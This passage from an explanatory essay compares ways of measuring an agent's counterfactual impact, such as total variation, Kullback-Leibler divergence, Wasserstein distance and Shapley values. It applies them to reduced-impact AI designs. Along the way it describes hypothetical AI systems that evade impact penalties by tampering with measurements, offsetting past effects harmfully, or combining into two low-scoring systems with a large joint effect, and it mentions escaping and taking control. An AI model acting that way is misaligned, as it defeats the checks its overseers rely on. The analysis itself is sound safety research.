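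*On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives two other interpretations of total variation. One is the smallest possible chance that the futures with and without the agent differ, over all the ways of pairing them. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the three pairings in the earlier table gave the agent a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing the outcome. Total variation is 0.2, the lowest of these. It therefore sets a minimum for how likely the agent is to make a realised difference.

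Total variation also limits the expected difference in value. If every possible future is worth between 60 and 100 and the total variation is 0.2, the expected difference can't be more than 40 × 0.2 = 8, whichever classes of futures are the good ones. This limit isn't much use when the range of possible values is enormous. If the best future is worth a billion billion times as much as the next century, and the worst is worth nothing, a total variation of one in a billion still allows an expected difference of a billion times the value of the next century.

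### Why Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite

Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(A) log(P(A)/Q(A))

The ratio P(A)/Q(A) measures how strongly finding the world in class A suggests that the agent was there. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the agent was there. If the better outcome has probability 0.7 under P and 0.5 under Q, the divergence is 0.082 using natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q changes it to 0.087, so the divergence isn't strictly a distance.

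If a class is possible with the agent but impossible without it, Q(A) is zero and the divergence is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this always happens if the description of the world includes the agent. "The system came on" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q. Swapping the distributions doesn't help, because "the system never came on" has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q. The divergence is therefore the same for a harmless system as for one that kills everyone.

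Leaving the agent out of the description solves this only if every remaining class is possible both with and without the agent. If the agent creates a one-in-a-million chance of something that would be impossible without it, the divergence is infinite, even though the agent might change the total variation by only a millionth. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded form of divergence instead, but leave open whether one would work.

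A bounded measure avoids infinity but might still fail to distinguish the tea from the massacre. If the classes include details about the agent, the two distributions have no class in common, so total variation is 1 in both cases. When the classes are that detailed, no single world is likely to have more than a tiny probability, so the maximum norm, which measures the largest gap, is close to zero in both cases.

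### A thousand classes

Suppose that without an agent the future is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 classes, and with the agent it is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 other classes. Each class's probability changes by 0.001, so the maximum norm is 0.001. Total variation is ½ × 2,000 × 0.001 = 1, the highest possible value, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite.

Suppose another agent raises the probability of one class from 0.5 to 0.502 and lowers the probability of the only other class to match. The maximum norm and the total variation are both 0.002. The maximum norm is therefore twice as large for this slight change as for replacing every possible future with a different one.

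Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest comparing only the general shape of the two distributions, such as their variance or number of peaks. Two uniform distributions over 1,000 classes can have exactly the same shape, and this comparison would then find no difference between them. They recognise the danger that a system could produce a similar-looking distribution that describes a very different world.

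The maximum norm cannot exceed the probability of the most probable single class. This limit is a serious problem for a measure with billions of variables, because each new variable divides the classes further. Thirty yes-or-no variables create more than a billion classes. The table shows what happens if an agent raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 for each of several independent variables.

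| Number of variables | Maximum norm | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Largest gap for one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.69 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻²²² | more than 0.99 | 20 | 0.1 |

Adding variables does not necessarily make the penalty harder to evade. Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to, because the system has to satisfy all the constraints at once, but their formula compares the probabilities of complete combinations of variables instead of constraining each variable separately. A system could wipe out humanity and still have a maximum norm close to zero if the weather and the other remaining variables were unpredictable enough to keep every combination improbable. The norm would be high only if the system made nearly all of the variables predictable at once.

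Total variation avoids this problem, but it approaches 1 when many variables change slightly, which makes it hard to distinguish slight changes from drastic ones. It also doesn't depend on how concentrated the new probabilities are. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten classes, each with a starting probability of 0.1, in which an agent rules out five. The total variation is 0.5 whether one surviving class has a probability of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, or all five have 0.2. The maximum norm falls from 0.5 in the first case to 0.1 in the second, and the divergence falls from 1.075 to 0.693 (taking the starting distribution as Q), so either would show that one outcome had become much more likely in the first case.

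Another solution is to compare the variables one at a time, as in the last column of the table. Naiff and Goel suggest something similar, the expected value of the largest difference in any feature:

D = E[max |φᵢ(with) − φᵢ(without)|]

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i. D doesn't shrink as the number of features grows, but the features need comparable units. Otherwise, a change of one person in the world's population would count the same as a change of one degree in its temperature. D can also be positive for an agent that has no effect. If a feature is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the tosses in the two worlds are independent, they will differ half the time, so D is 0.5 even though the agent hasn't changed the probability of heads.

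### How far apart the outcomes are

Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence don't depend on how similar the classes are to one another. Wasserstein distance does, but someone first has to supply a metric, d(a, b), for how far apart any two outcomes are. If a is the outcome with the agent and b the outcome without it, then

W = min E[d(a, b)]

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two distributions. It is also called earth mover's distance, because one can think of P and Q as piles of earth and W as the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the example of one pile at 0 and another at 10. All the earth has to move 10 units, so W is 10. Total variation is 1, and would still be 1 if the second pile were at 0.01.

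Machine-learning researchers use Wasserstein distance because it shrinks as a model gets closer to its target. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) considers distributions spread along two parallel lines. As the lines move together, Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero, but total variation doesn't fall until they coincide. The two measures also differ for a feature such as population. If the population was certain to be 9 billion and an agent makes it certain to be one person larger, the Wasserstein distance is one person. If the agent makes extinction certain instead, the distance is 9 billion people, but total variation is 1 in both cases.

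Wasserstein distance can also be large when an agent creates only a small chance of an extreme outcome. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n increases, the total variation distance falls towards zero, but the Wasserstein distance remains n × 1/n = 1. Someone who thinks that tiny changes in the probability of extinction matter enormously therefore has reason to prefer Wasserstein distance to total variation.

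In the 1,000-class example, the Wasserstein distance W could vary widely. Gibbs and Su prove that, for a finite number of outcomes, W lies between the total variation multiplied by the smallest distance between two outcomes and the total variation multiplied by the largest. If the total variation is 1 and these distances are 1 and 50, W is between 1 and 50. It would be near 1 if the agent had replaced each future with a close neighbour.

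Some features, such as temperature, have an obvious metric, but forms of government don't. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a preprint about AI consciousness that also compares futures with and without an intervention, recommends Wasserstein distance when a meaningful metric exists and suggests that total variation may be more suitable for discrete states. A purely physical metric can give absurd results. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI system slightly disturbs the Earth's balance, so that the planets' orbits are noticeably different in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this would be a far larger change than killing every human.

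One could use value as the metric, so that futures worth 100 and 60 are 40 apart. If the better future has probability 0.7 under one distribution and 0.5 under the other, W is 0.2 × 40 = 8, the same as the expected difference. The two measures differ when an agent replaces a future certain to be worth 80 with an even chance of 60 or 100, since the expected difference is then 0 and W is 20. Wasserstein distance would then show that the agent had made the future riskier. However, using it would require settling the questions about value that a distance was supposed to avoid.

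### Direction and value

Even with a good metric, a distance measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good or bad. Total variation is 0.2 whether an agent raises the probability of extinction from 0.3 to 0.5, lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, or moves a probability of 0.2 between two futures that everyone considers equally good.

This may be acceptable to someone designing a low-impact system. Armstrong and Levinstein say they really want low *negative* impact, but they can't define the negative impacts in advance, so they start by penalising all impacts. A philanthropist using the same measure to choose between projects might fund one that made extinction more likely. The philanthropist needs at least to specify some desirable outcomes and ask whether each project makes them more or less likely.

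Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, take this approach to the problem of what to do when a machine-learning model predicts something bad. They consider a sequence of variables that ends in a target, Y, and choose a set of desired values for it, S. A decision-maker can set some of the earlier variables or let them take their natural values. The "influence power" of a variable V is

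max M(Y in S | someone sets V) − E[M(Y in S | V takes its natural value)]

Here M is the highest probability of success the decision-maker can achieve from then on. The maximum is over the values someone could give V, and the expectation is over the values V might take naturally. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if setting V does more harm than good.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has a 50 per cent chance of carrying an allergy gene. A drug always cures people without the gene and never cures people with it, while 40 per cent of patients recover without the drug. A skin test detects the gene in 90 per cent of carriers and never gives a false positive. If the doctor performs the test, the chance of a positive result is 45 per cent. The doctor then withholds the drug, and the patient has a 40 per cent chance of recovery. After a negative result, the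 doctor gives the drug, which works if the patient doesn't have the gene. The total chance of recovery with the test is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.68. Without the test, the best choice is to give everyone the drug, and the chance of recovery is 0.5. The example assumes that the test would happen 10 per cent of the time anyway, so the natural chance of recovery is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.518. Although the test doesn't cure anyone, its influence power is 0.68 − 0.518 = 0.162.

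In another of their examples, a variable has an influence power of −0.15 because its natural value provides information about a hidden condition. Someone who sets it artificially loses that information and makes a worse decision later.

Influence power also depends on the order of the variables. Tao and colleagues describe a target that succeeds only if two variables are both 1, when both would almost certainly be 0 without intervention. Changing either one by itself achieves almost nothing. But the earlier variable has an influence power close to 1, because the decision-maker can set it to 1 and then set the later one to 1 too. If no change to the earlier variable is assumed, their definition gives the later one an influence power close to 0, because the decision-maker can no longer change the earlier one. Northcott's measure would treat the two alike, as it did the British and Prussian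 armies at Waterloo.

Tao and colleagues tested a method that changes only variables with positive influence power. In a simulated medical task similar to the skin-test example, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best alternative. They also simulated a coral reef in Bermuda, using equations fitted to 50 observations, and tried to keep its growth within a desired range by changing up to five environmental variables. Their method succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for changing all five and 2 per cent for changing none. These simulated results don't show that the method would work on a real reef.

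The horizon in this framework is a fixed list of variables rather than a number of years. The medical task has four variables before the target and the reef task has ten, and the measure ignores anything that happens after the target. To apply it to the next thousand years, someone would have to choose a single outcome at the end, list in order the important variables that come before it, and estimate how each depends on the earlier ones.

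## Choosing the world to compare with

Whether a measure uses value or probability, its result depends as much on the future without the agent as on the future with it. But "without the agent" can describe several worlds. Suppose a health minister runs a vaccination campaign that saves 1,000 lives.

| "Without the minister" means | What happens instead | Lives saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
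| She is in office but does nothing | The money stays in the bank | 0 | 1,000 |
| She does the next most likely thing | She builds clinics | 700 | 300 |
| Somebody else has her job | Her deputy runs a slightly worse campaign | 900 | 100 |
| She never existed | Nobody founds the vaccine factory she set up when she was young, and another minister manages without it | 400 | 600 |

Each figure is useful for a different question. The minister needs the 300 when she chooses between a campaign and clinics. A prime minister who is thinking of replacing her with the deputy needs the 100. A biographer might want the 600, because it includes something she did long before she took office. The 1,000 is the total effect of the campaign, and it would measure her own contribution only if the money would otherwise have gone unspent.

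### The closest world

The best-known theory of what would have happened otherwise is the philosopher David Lewis's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. A world is closer if it exactly matches the actual world across more of space and time and has fewer and smaller violations of the laws of nature, which Lewis calls miracles.

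Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at 8.00, fries it and eats it. What would have happened if she hadn't cracked it? In one possible world, everything matches actual history until just before 8.00, when a small miracle stops her. The ordinary laws then take over, and she never eats the egg. In another, she doesn't crack the egg, but everything from just after 8.00 matches actual history. That world needs many miracles, because there has to be an egg in the pan, a shell in the bin and a false memory of cracking it. The first world is closer to the actual world, so without the cracking there would have been no fried egg.

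The resulting rule is to construct a baseline by keeping the past as it was, making the smallest change that removes the event, and letting the world run on from there. This excludes "backtracking", the inference that if an event hadn't happened, its causes must have been missing too. The rule doesn't settle which of the minister's four baselines to use, so someone still has to decide whether to remove her birth, her appointment or a single decision.

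Lewis also extended the theory to chance. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, and someone turns a dial, which makes an explosion much more likely. The bomb explodes, but it might have exploded even if nobody had turned the dial. Lewis still counts turning the dial as a cause, because otherwise the chance of an explosion would have been much lower. He is in effect using an expected difference to explain something that has already happened.

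### Conditioning and intervening

Someone with historical records might estimate the baseline from cases in which the agent was absent, which statisticians call conditioning on the absence. This can give a very different answer from intervening, which means removing the agent while leaving earlier conditions unchanged.

Suppose half the years in some region are tense and half are calm. An envoy visits in 90 per cent of the tense years and 10 per cent of the calm ones. In a tense year, the chance of war is 40 per cent if she visits and 60 per cent if she doesn't. Calm years never lead to war.

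War then breaks out in 36 per cent of the years when she visits (0.9 × 0.4) and in 6 per cent of the years when she stays at home (0.1 × 0.6). Conditioning makes her look dangerous because she tends to visit when war is already likely. But if a cancelled flight had kept her at home in the years when she went, war would have broken out in 54 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.6), so her visits reduce the risk by 18 percentage points.

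Armstrong and Levinstein define their measures by conditioning on whether the AI system turns on, though they note that a counterfactual comparison might be better for someone interested in what the system causes. The choice matters less in their set-up because the signal that turns the system on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. A random fluctuation in the gas has very little to do with the state of the world, so the worlds where the signal fails should otherwise be much like the worlds where it gets through.

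They also point out that if the system failed to start, people would probably switch it on again. The world "without" the system would then soon contain it, and the comparison would measure only the effect of a short delay.

### Baselines for a system that keeps acting

An AI system that takes many actions has to keep comparing the world with some baseline. Naiff and Goel review three options for that baseline.

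The first option is to compare with the world as it was when the system started. But other people and natural processes also change the world, so the system would have a reason to undo those changes. Naiff and Goel call this the interference problem. People make a related mistake when they compare a country at the end of a president's term with the country on inauguration day and attribute the whole change to the president.

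The second option is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. This keeps changes that would have happened anyway out of the score, but a system that has already had a large effect can lower its score by reversing that effect, even when the reversal does harm. This is called offsetting. Suppose the system drained a marsh ten years ago and a town now stands on the site. The baseline still has a marsh there, so flooding the town would bring the world closer to the baseline in that respect. Naiff and Goel don't think all offsetting is bad. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close the door afterwards. The danger increases with time, as other people make plans that depend on the change.

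The third option is the world in which the system stops acting now. This baseline gives the system no reason to undo its past actions, but stopping isn't always harmless. If a self-driving car stops steering as it enters a bend, it crashes. Driving safely round the bend then counts as a large impact, because the car crashes in the baseline world.

This third baseline can also miss delayed effects. To score an action, the system forecasts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compares this with a forecast in which it does nothing from the start. If the forecasts cover only a month, harm that appears after a year doesn't count. The system could instead choose a plan for the year and compare it with a year of inaction. But it would then have a reason to offset its own effects within that year, and it would still miss anything that happened later.

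### Two causes that are each sufficient

Even with a well-chosen baseline, everyone who contributed to an outcome can get a score of zero. Suppose Ann and Ben each throw a bucket of water on a fire, and either bucket alone would have put it out. They save a house worth 10. Without Ann, Ben would still have saved it, so her counterfactual difference is 10 − 10 = 0. Ben's is 0 for the same reason. If neither had been there, the house would have burned down, so the pair made a difference of 10.

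The second cause may not even have to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds back only because he sees her pull the trigger. The dictator would have died without her, yet she obviously killed him. Lewis therefore defines causation by a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet would not have been in the air if she hadn't taken aim, and by then the second assassin had given up, so the death depended on the bullet. Her taking aim therefore counts as a cause of the death, even though the death didn't depend on it.

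Philosophers still disagree about how to define causation in such cases. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories can't handle all the standard examples. Theories that give the right answer for overdetermination and for the assassins give the wrong one for "switches", such as a signalman sending a train down one of two tracks that both lead to the same station. But a better theory of causation wouldn't change the assassin's score. Although she caused the death, her counterfactual difference to whether the dictator died is still 0, because he would have died anyway.

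### Simultaneous discovery

If several people would have made the same discovery, the person who made it first might have made little difference to the long-run future. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

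The sociologist Robert Merton developed this idea. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", and that those made only once need a special explanation. Part of the evidence is that other scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, which had remained unknown after his death. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the right knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem.

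But a list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for studies that counted all the discoveries in a field, including those made by only one person or team. In structural biology, where nearly every team submits its results to the same database, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that about 2.5 per cent of projects lost out to somebody else's. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02 per cent.

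Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. He warns that the yearly chance may not stay constant. Still, some evidence suggests that ideas can go undiscovered for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned, after the Cold War, that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

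Important discoveries are probably more likely than others to be made by someone else if the original discoverer fails. Clancy reports that the proteins most likely to attract citations also attract far more research teams. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody has made the discovery falls to 12 per cent after 20 years. Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant technology was invented by separate teams at nearly the same time, perhaps because important problems attract more teams. Clancy suspects that the discoveries most dependent on one person are those whose importance nobody could see beforehand, because few people were looking for them.

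The discoverer's counterfactual difference is then how much sooner the discovery is made. If the chance that somebody else would make it is a constant 10 per cent a year, the discoverer brings it forward by 10 years on average. If the chance is 2.5 per cent, the average is 40 years. Having the discovery sooner can still be worth a lot, but much less than the discovery itself.

Ord applies this reasoning to speed-ups. The agricultural revolution seems to have greatly accelerated human progress, but farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. He concludes that it would probably have happened anyway, and that starting it earlier was therefore only an advancement. In the million-year example, a 1 per cent speed-up with a fixed end date was worth 49,505. If the same speed-up would otherwise have begun 100 years later, starting it now puts humanity only about a year ahead,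 which is worth about 9.

Ord doesn't think every speed-up shrinks in this way. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it hadn't started as it did, and the phonetic alphabet arose only once. But an invention that arose only once might still have been made later by someone else, since people who already have an alphabet, for example, don't need to invent one.

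### Causes that only work together

When an outcome requires two causes, each gets credit for the whole effect, as the British and Prussian armies do for the victory at Waterloo. Suppose the fire is bigger and putting it out takes both buckets. Ann and Ben then score 10 each, although the house is worth only 10.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example in which these scores might lead to a bad decision. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of value, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. Each has a counterfactual difference of 15 if they choose the joint project, but only 10 if they choose separate projects. Sempere argues that two people who both wanted the highest score would choose the joint project, even though the separate projects produce 20 units in total.

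He recommends using the Shapley value instead, which comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the people involved join one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, a person's contribution is the total value just after they join minus the total just before. Their Shapley value is the average of these contributions. For person i in a group of n people, it is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

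Here S is the set of people who joined before i, v is the value that a set of people produces, and the sum covers all n! orders.

Ann and Ben can join in two orders. If either bucket is enough to put out the fire, whoever comes first adds 10 and the other adds 0. If both buckets are needed, the first person adds 0 and the second adds 10. Each person comes first in one order and second in the other, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 5 in both cases.

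| | Either bucket is enough | The fire takes both buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither person | 0 | 0 |
| Value with one person | 10 | 0 |
| Value with both | 10 | 10 |
| Plain counterfactual difference of each | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the plain differences | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 10 | 10 |

The Shapley value is the only rule with four attractive properties. The scores add up to the total value, people who contribute equally get equal scores, someone who never adds anything gets 0, and the scores for two projects combined are the sums of the scores for each. The order in which people actually joined also doesn't affect the scores, so a donor can't claim all the value of a joint project by waiting until everybody else has paid.

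Shapley values can also allocate blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model. The first copy does all the damage, and if any one person hadn't released it, the others still would have. If the total damage is 10 million units, each person has a plain difference of 0 and a Shapley value of −1 million.

However, a Shapley value doesn't show what would happen without someone. Ann scores 5 whether the house would have survived or burned down without her. Calculating a Shapley value also requires more baselines. With two people, an analyst has to compare four worlds: one with neither person, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. With ten people, there are 1,024. At most one of these worlds ever exists, and the analyst has to guess the long-run future of the others.

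### Choosing what to do

Someone deciding whether to act needs to compare what will happen if they do with what will happen if they don't. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two treatments. The first would save four lives, but another donor is certain to pay for it if this one doesn't, and extra money would save nobody else. The second would save one life, and nobody else will pay for it. If both donors count as able to fund the first treatment, this donor's Shapley value is 2 for the first treatment and 1 for the second. But one more person will live if this donor chooses the second, because the other donor will then pay to save the four.

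The plain counterfactual also leads to better decisions in Sempere's example than he suggests. If Bob has already committed his money to the joint project, Alice should join him, because together they produce 15 units and her separate project would produce only 10. If Bob has already chosen a separate project, she should choose one too, because paying half the cost of the joint project achieves nothing. Her decision depends on Bob's, so she can't make it by comparing the scores of 15 and 10, which come from situations in which he behaves differently.

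Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the calculation should treat Bob's commitment as a fixed part of the world. Alice is then the only agent left in the calculation, and as Sempere notes, the Shapley value for a single agent equals the plain counterfactual difference. So this reply avoids the bad advice by going back to the plain comparison.

The argument for Shapley values is more persuasive when nobody has committed yet. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that donors who cooperate can overcount or undercount their contributions and choose badly as a result. It calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases, which is too strong. If Alice and Bob can agree on a plan, they can treat themselves as one agent and see that 20 is more than 15. If they can't, each has to predict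 how the other will respond, and a plain comparison can include that response. Shapley values are more useful for sharing credit afterwards, or for rewarding people in ways that encourage cooperation.

### Two halves of a laser's aim

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use a joint cause to get a large effect from AI systems that are each supposed to have a small one. In their example, people want to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact system wouldn't help, because deflecting an asteroid has a very large impact. So the designers build two systems, one to calculate the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other to calculate its vertical coordinate.

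Each system considers only what happens if the other is off, even if the other is almost certainly on. In that case, the laser will miss because it lacks the second coordinate, so each system can supply the correct coordinate and still count as low impact. Since both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. In Shapley terms, each system scores itself as if it were the first to join, when its contribution is 0. If it scored itself as the second to join, it would get credit for the whole deflection.

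The designers hope that each system would still avoid harmful side effects, such as escaping and taking control of the world, because those would count as a large impact even with the other system off. But the plan works only if neither system finds out about the other. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to act as though the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined.

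The same gap in the scoring is also dangerous because a series of AI systems could each have a low impact but a large combined impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and don't claim to have shown there are no others.

### Where one event ends and another begins

An analyst can also change the scores by grouping causes differently, even when both groupings are accurate. Scored separately, Ann and Ben each make a difference of 0 to the small fire, but scored together as "the neighbours' response", they make a difference of 10.

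AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) applies this point to the claim that advanced AI deserves attention because it will change the world more than other developments. It isn't clear what counts as one development. It could be advanced AI, a single improvement to an algorithm, or all of modern science. Grouping more things together makes a development bigger, so calling one especially big doesn't mean much until the others are defined on a comparable scale.

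Shapley values don't solve this problem, because they also depend on the grouping. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people where the government vaccinates 3 million, and a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 to get vaccinated. The reminders would be useless without the government's programme. If we count the government as one agent, the charity's Shapley value is half of 500,000, or 250,000 vaccinations. If we count it as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's value falls to one eleventh of 500,000, or about 45,000. The charity's plain counterfactual difference is 500,000 however we divide up the government.

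Lumping can also lead people to count part of an event as one of its effects. Lewis requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. You wouldn't have written "Larry" if you hadn't written "rr", but writing "rr" didn't cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of writing "Larry". Similarly, someone who includes the spread of steam engines in "the industrial revolution" can't also count it as one of the industrial revolution's effects.

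The more we group together as a single cause, the harder it is to find a sensible baseline. AI Impacts asks whether the claim about AI compares the future with a world that never has AI, or with a world that stays much as it is now forever. Both worlds are very unlikely, and comparing the future with either doesn't tell us how much good someone could do by trying to influence AI. That depends on what would happen if they worked on something else instead. The future could be almost the same either way, even if AI has an enormous effect on it.

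## Choosing which features of the world count

After choosing an agent and a baseline, an analyst still has to decide which facts about the two futures to compare. If the comparison includes too many facts, everyone makes the largest possible difference. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an AI system does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the rearrangement grows with time. If the futures are described down to the atoms, the total variation distance is therefore 1 whether a person lived quietly or started a war.

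If a measure counts too few features of the world, almost nobody appears to make a difference. For example, if the only feature is whether the Earth still has a moon in 2100, a quiet person and a warmonger both score about 0.

A useful coarse-graining lies somewhere in between. Hardly anyone cares if the US president's atoms shift slightly to one side, so a sensible list of features would leave that out.

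### Why more detail never lowers the score

Merging two classes of worlds cannot raise total variation distance. Suppose the classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ with the agent and q₁ and q₂ without it. Before the merger, they add |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| to the sum of the gaps. Afterwards, they add |(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂)|, which is no larger because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The distance falls if the agent makes one class more probable and the other less, because the two changes then partly or wholly cancel.

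Every coarser description comes from a series of such mergers, so its total variation is never higher than that of the finer description it came from. Total variation is 0 when all worlds form a single class, and it can rise as high as 1 as the description becomes more detailed.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of winning an election in 2100, whether or not a certain agent ever lives. A parish register with the agent's name in it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving until then if the agent lives, and can't exist otherwise.

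| Features | Number of classes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Who wins | 2 | 0 |
| Who wins, and whether the register survives | 4 | 0.3 |
| Who wins, and whether the agent ever existed | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, "Alice wins and the agent existed" has a probability of 0.5 with the agent and 0 without. These probabilities are reversed for "Alice wins and the agent never existed", and the same goes for Bob. The score is half the sum of these four gaps of 0.5, which is 1. Depending on the register's chance of survival, the score could be anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the agent has no effect on the election.

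An analyst should therefore leave out features that merely record the agent's presence. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude an AI system's own electricity consumption, but would allow the whole county's consumption if the system's share were too small to notice. This line is harder to draw for a person. A gravestone only records that someone existed, but grandchildren do that and may also be the person's largest effect on the future.

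Some details matter a great deal, however. Suppose there will be a war in the north without the agent and a war in the south with the agent. The total variation is 0 if the feature is the number of wars, but 1 if the feature is where they happen, and the location surely matters to people in both regions. *The mathematics of reduced impact* warns against grouping together worlds that we would find very different, which can make the total variation too low, and against separating worlds that we consider virtually identical, which can make it too high.

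A score for a coarse description is still useful as a minimum. If the total variation is 0.2 when the only feature is the form of government, it will be at least 0.2 for any longer list that includes the form of government. But a score of 0 for the form of government alone doesn't show that the agent made no difference to anything else.

### A very long list

Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to use millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the Shanghai stock exchange, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They hope that a system couldn't do anything drastic without disturbing some of these features, though they don't claim that the features matter in themselves.

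Nobody would have to measure all these features, because the system only needs to estimate how it would affect them. The definitions don't have to be perfect either. For example, the stock exchange's closing figures could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry only noise, but the signal would still help sort worlds into classes.

The obvious objection is that a powerful system might change the world while keeping every reading normal. *The mathematics of reduced impact* concedes that a system could in theory take over the cosmos without much effect on GDP or the number of funny cat pictures people look at, but considers tampering with the measurements more likely. One commenter on the post objects that a huge penalty covering the whole world would give a system a reason to exert a lot of power to hold everything in place.

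Another commenter replies that the system can always do nothing. If completing the task is worth at most 1, the system will never accept a penalty of more than 1 to complete it. The designers then need a penalty that is reliably above 1 for drastic actions and low enough for some useful ones. This seems right, but it requires a coarse-graining on which useful actions have very little effect. A longer list of features makes such a coarse-graining harder to find, because each feature added to catch a dangerous system can raise the total variation for a harmless one but never lower it.

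Every feature on a long list also counts equally unless somebody assigns weights, so a change in Io's rotation counts as much as a change in whether humanity survives. Assigning weights means deciding what is important, which the long list was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Large objects

A simpler approach is to ignore atoms and track large physical objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. The features might then come from physics, without anyone having to choose them. Naiff and Goel reject this approach because of the orbit-imbalance case mentioned earlier, in which a shift in the planets' orbits a billion years from now outweighs everyone's death.

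The approach fails badly. Everyone alive weighs about 400 million tonnes in total, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes. If we multiply mass by distance, moving the Earth by one millimetre counts for about as much as carrying all of humanity 15 million kilometres into space. A system that minimised this kind of change would have a reason to kill everyone if that helped it put the Earth back where it was.

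Looking only a century ahead would remove the problem with the orbits, but not its cause. A landslide of one cubic kilometre of rock on an uninhabited island moves about six times the mass of everyone alive, so a measure based on mass moved would rank it far above a new constitution. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to humans.

### Only value

If we need to know what matters to people, we could make value the only feature. Two worlds would then belong to the same class whenever they were equally good. A change in the planets' orbits would count only if it made the world better or worse.

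But the result of this measure depends on what we consider valuable. Suppose an agent causes the world to have 20 billion people with a wellbeing of 3 each instead of 10 billion with a wellbeing of 6 each. Total wellbeing is 60 billion either way, so someone who cares only about the total would find no difference. Someone who cares about the average would find that the agent had halved the value of the world. Someone who also cares about animals would need to know how the extra 10 billion people affect them, for example through their diet.

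Even people who agree about value might not want to group worlds this way. An agent that replaced every language and religion with equally good ones would score 0, which a historian would find absurd. Naiff and Goel give the example of a system that restrains a person it predicts might commit a crime. The value of doing so is debatable and perhaps slightly positive, but they think the system should avoid it because the impact is high. They suggest ruling out actions with high impact and low or very uncertain value, which requires measuring impact and value separately.

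### Many goals at once

Another way to avoid choosing one theory of value is to use a large number of them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose the penalty

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|

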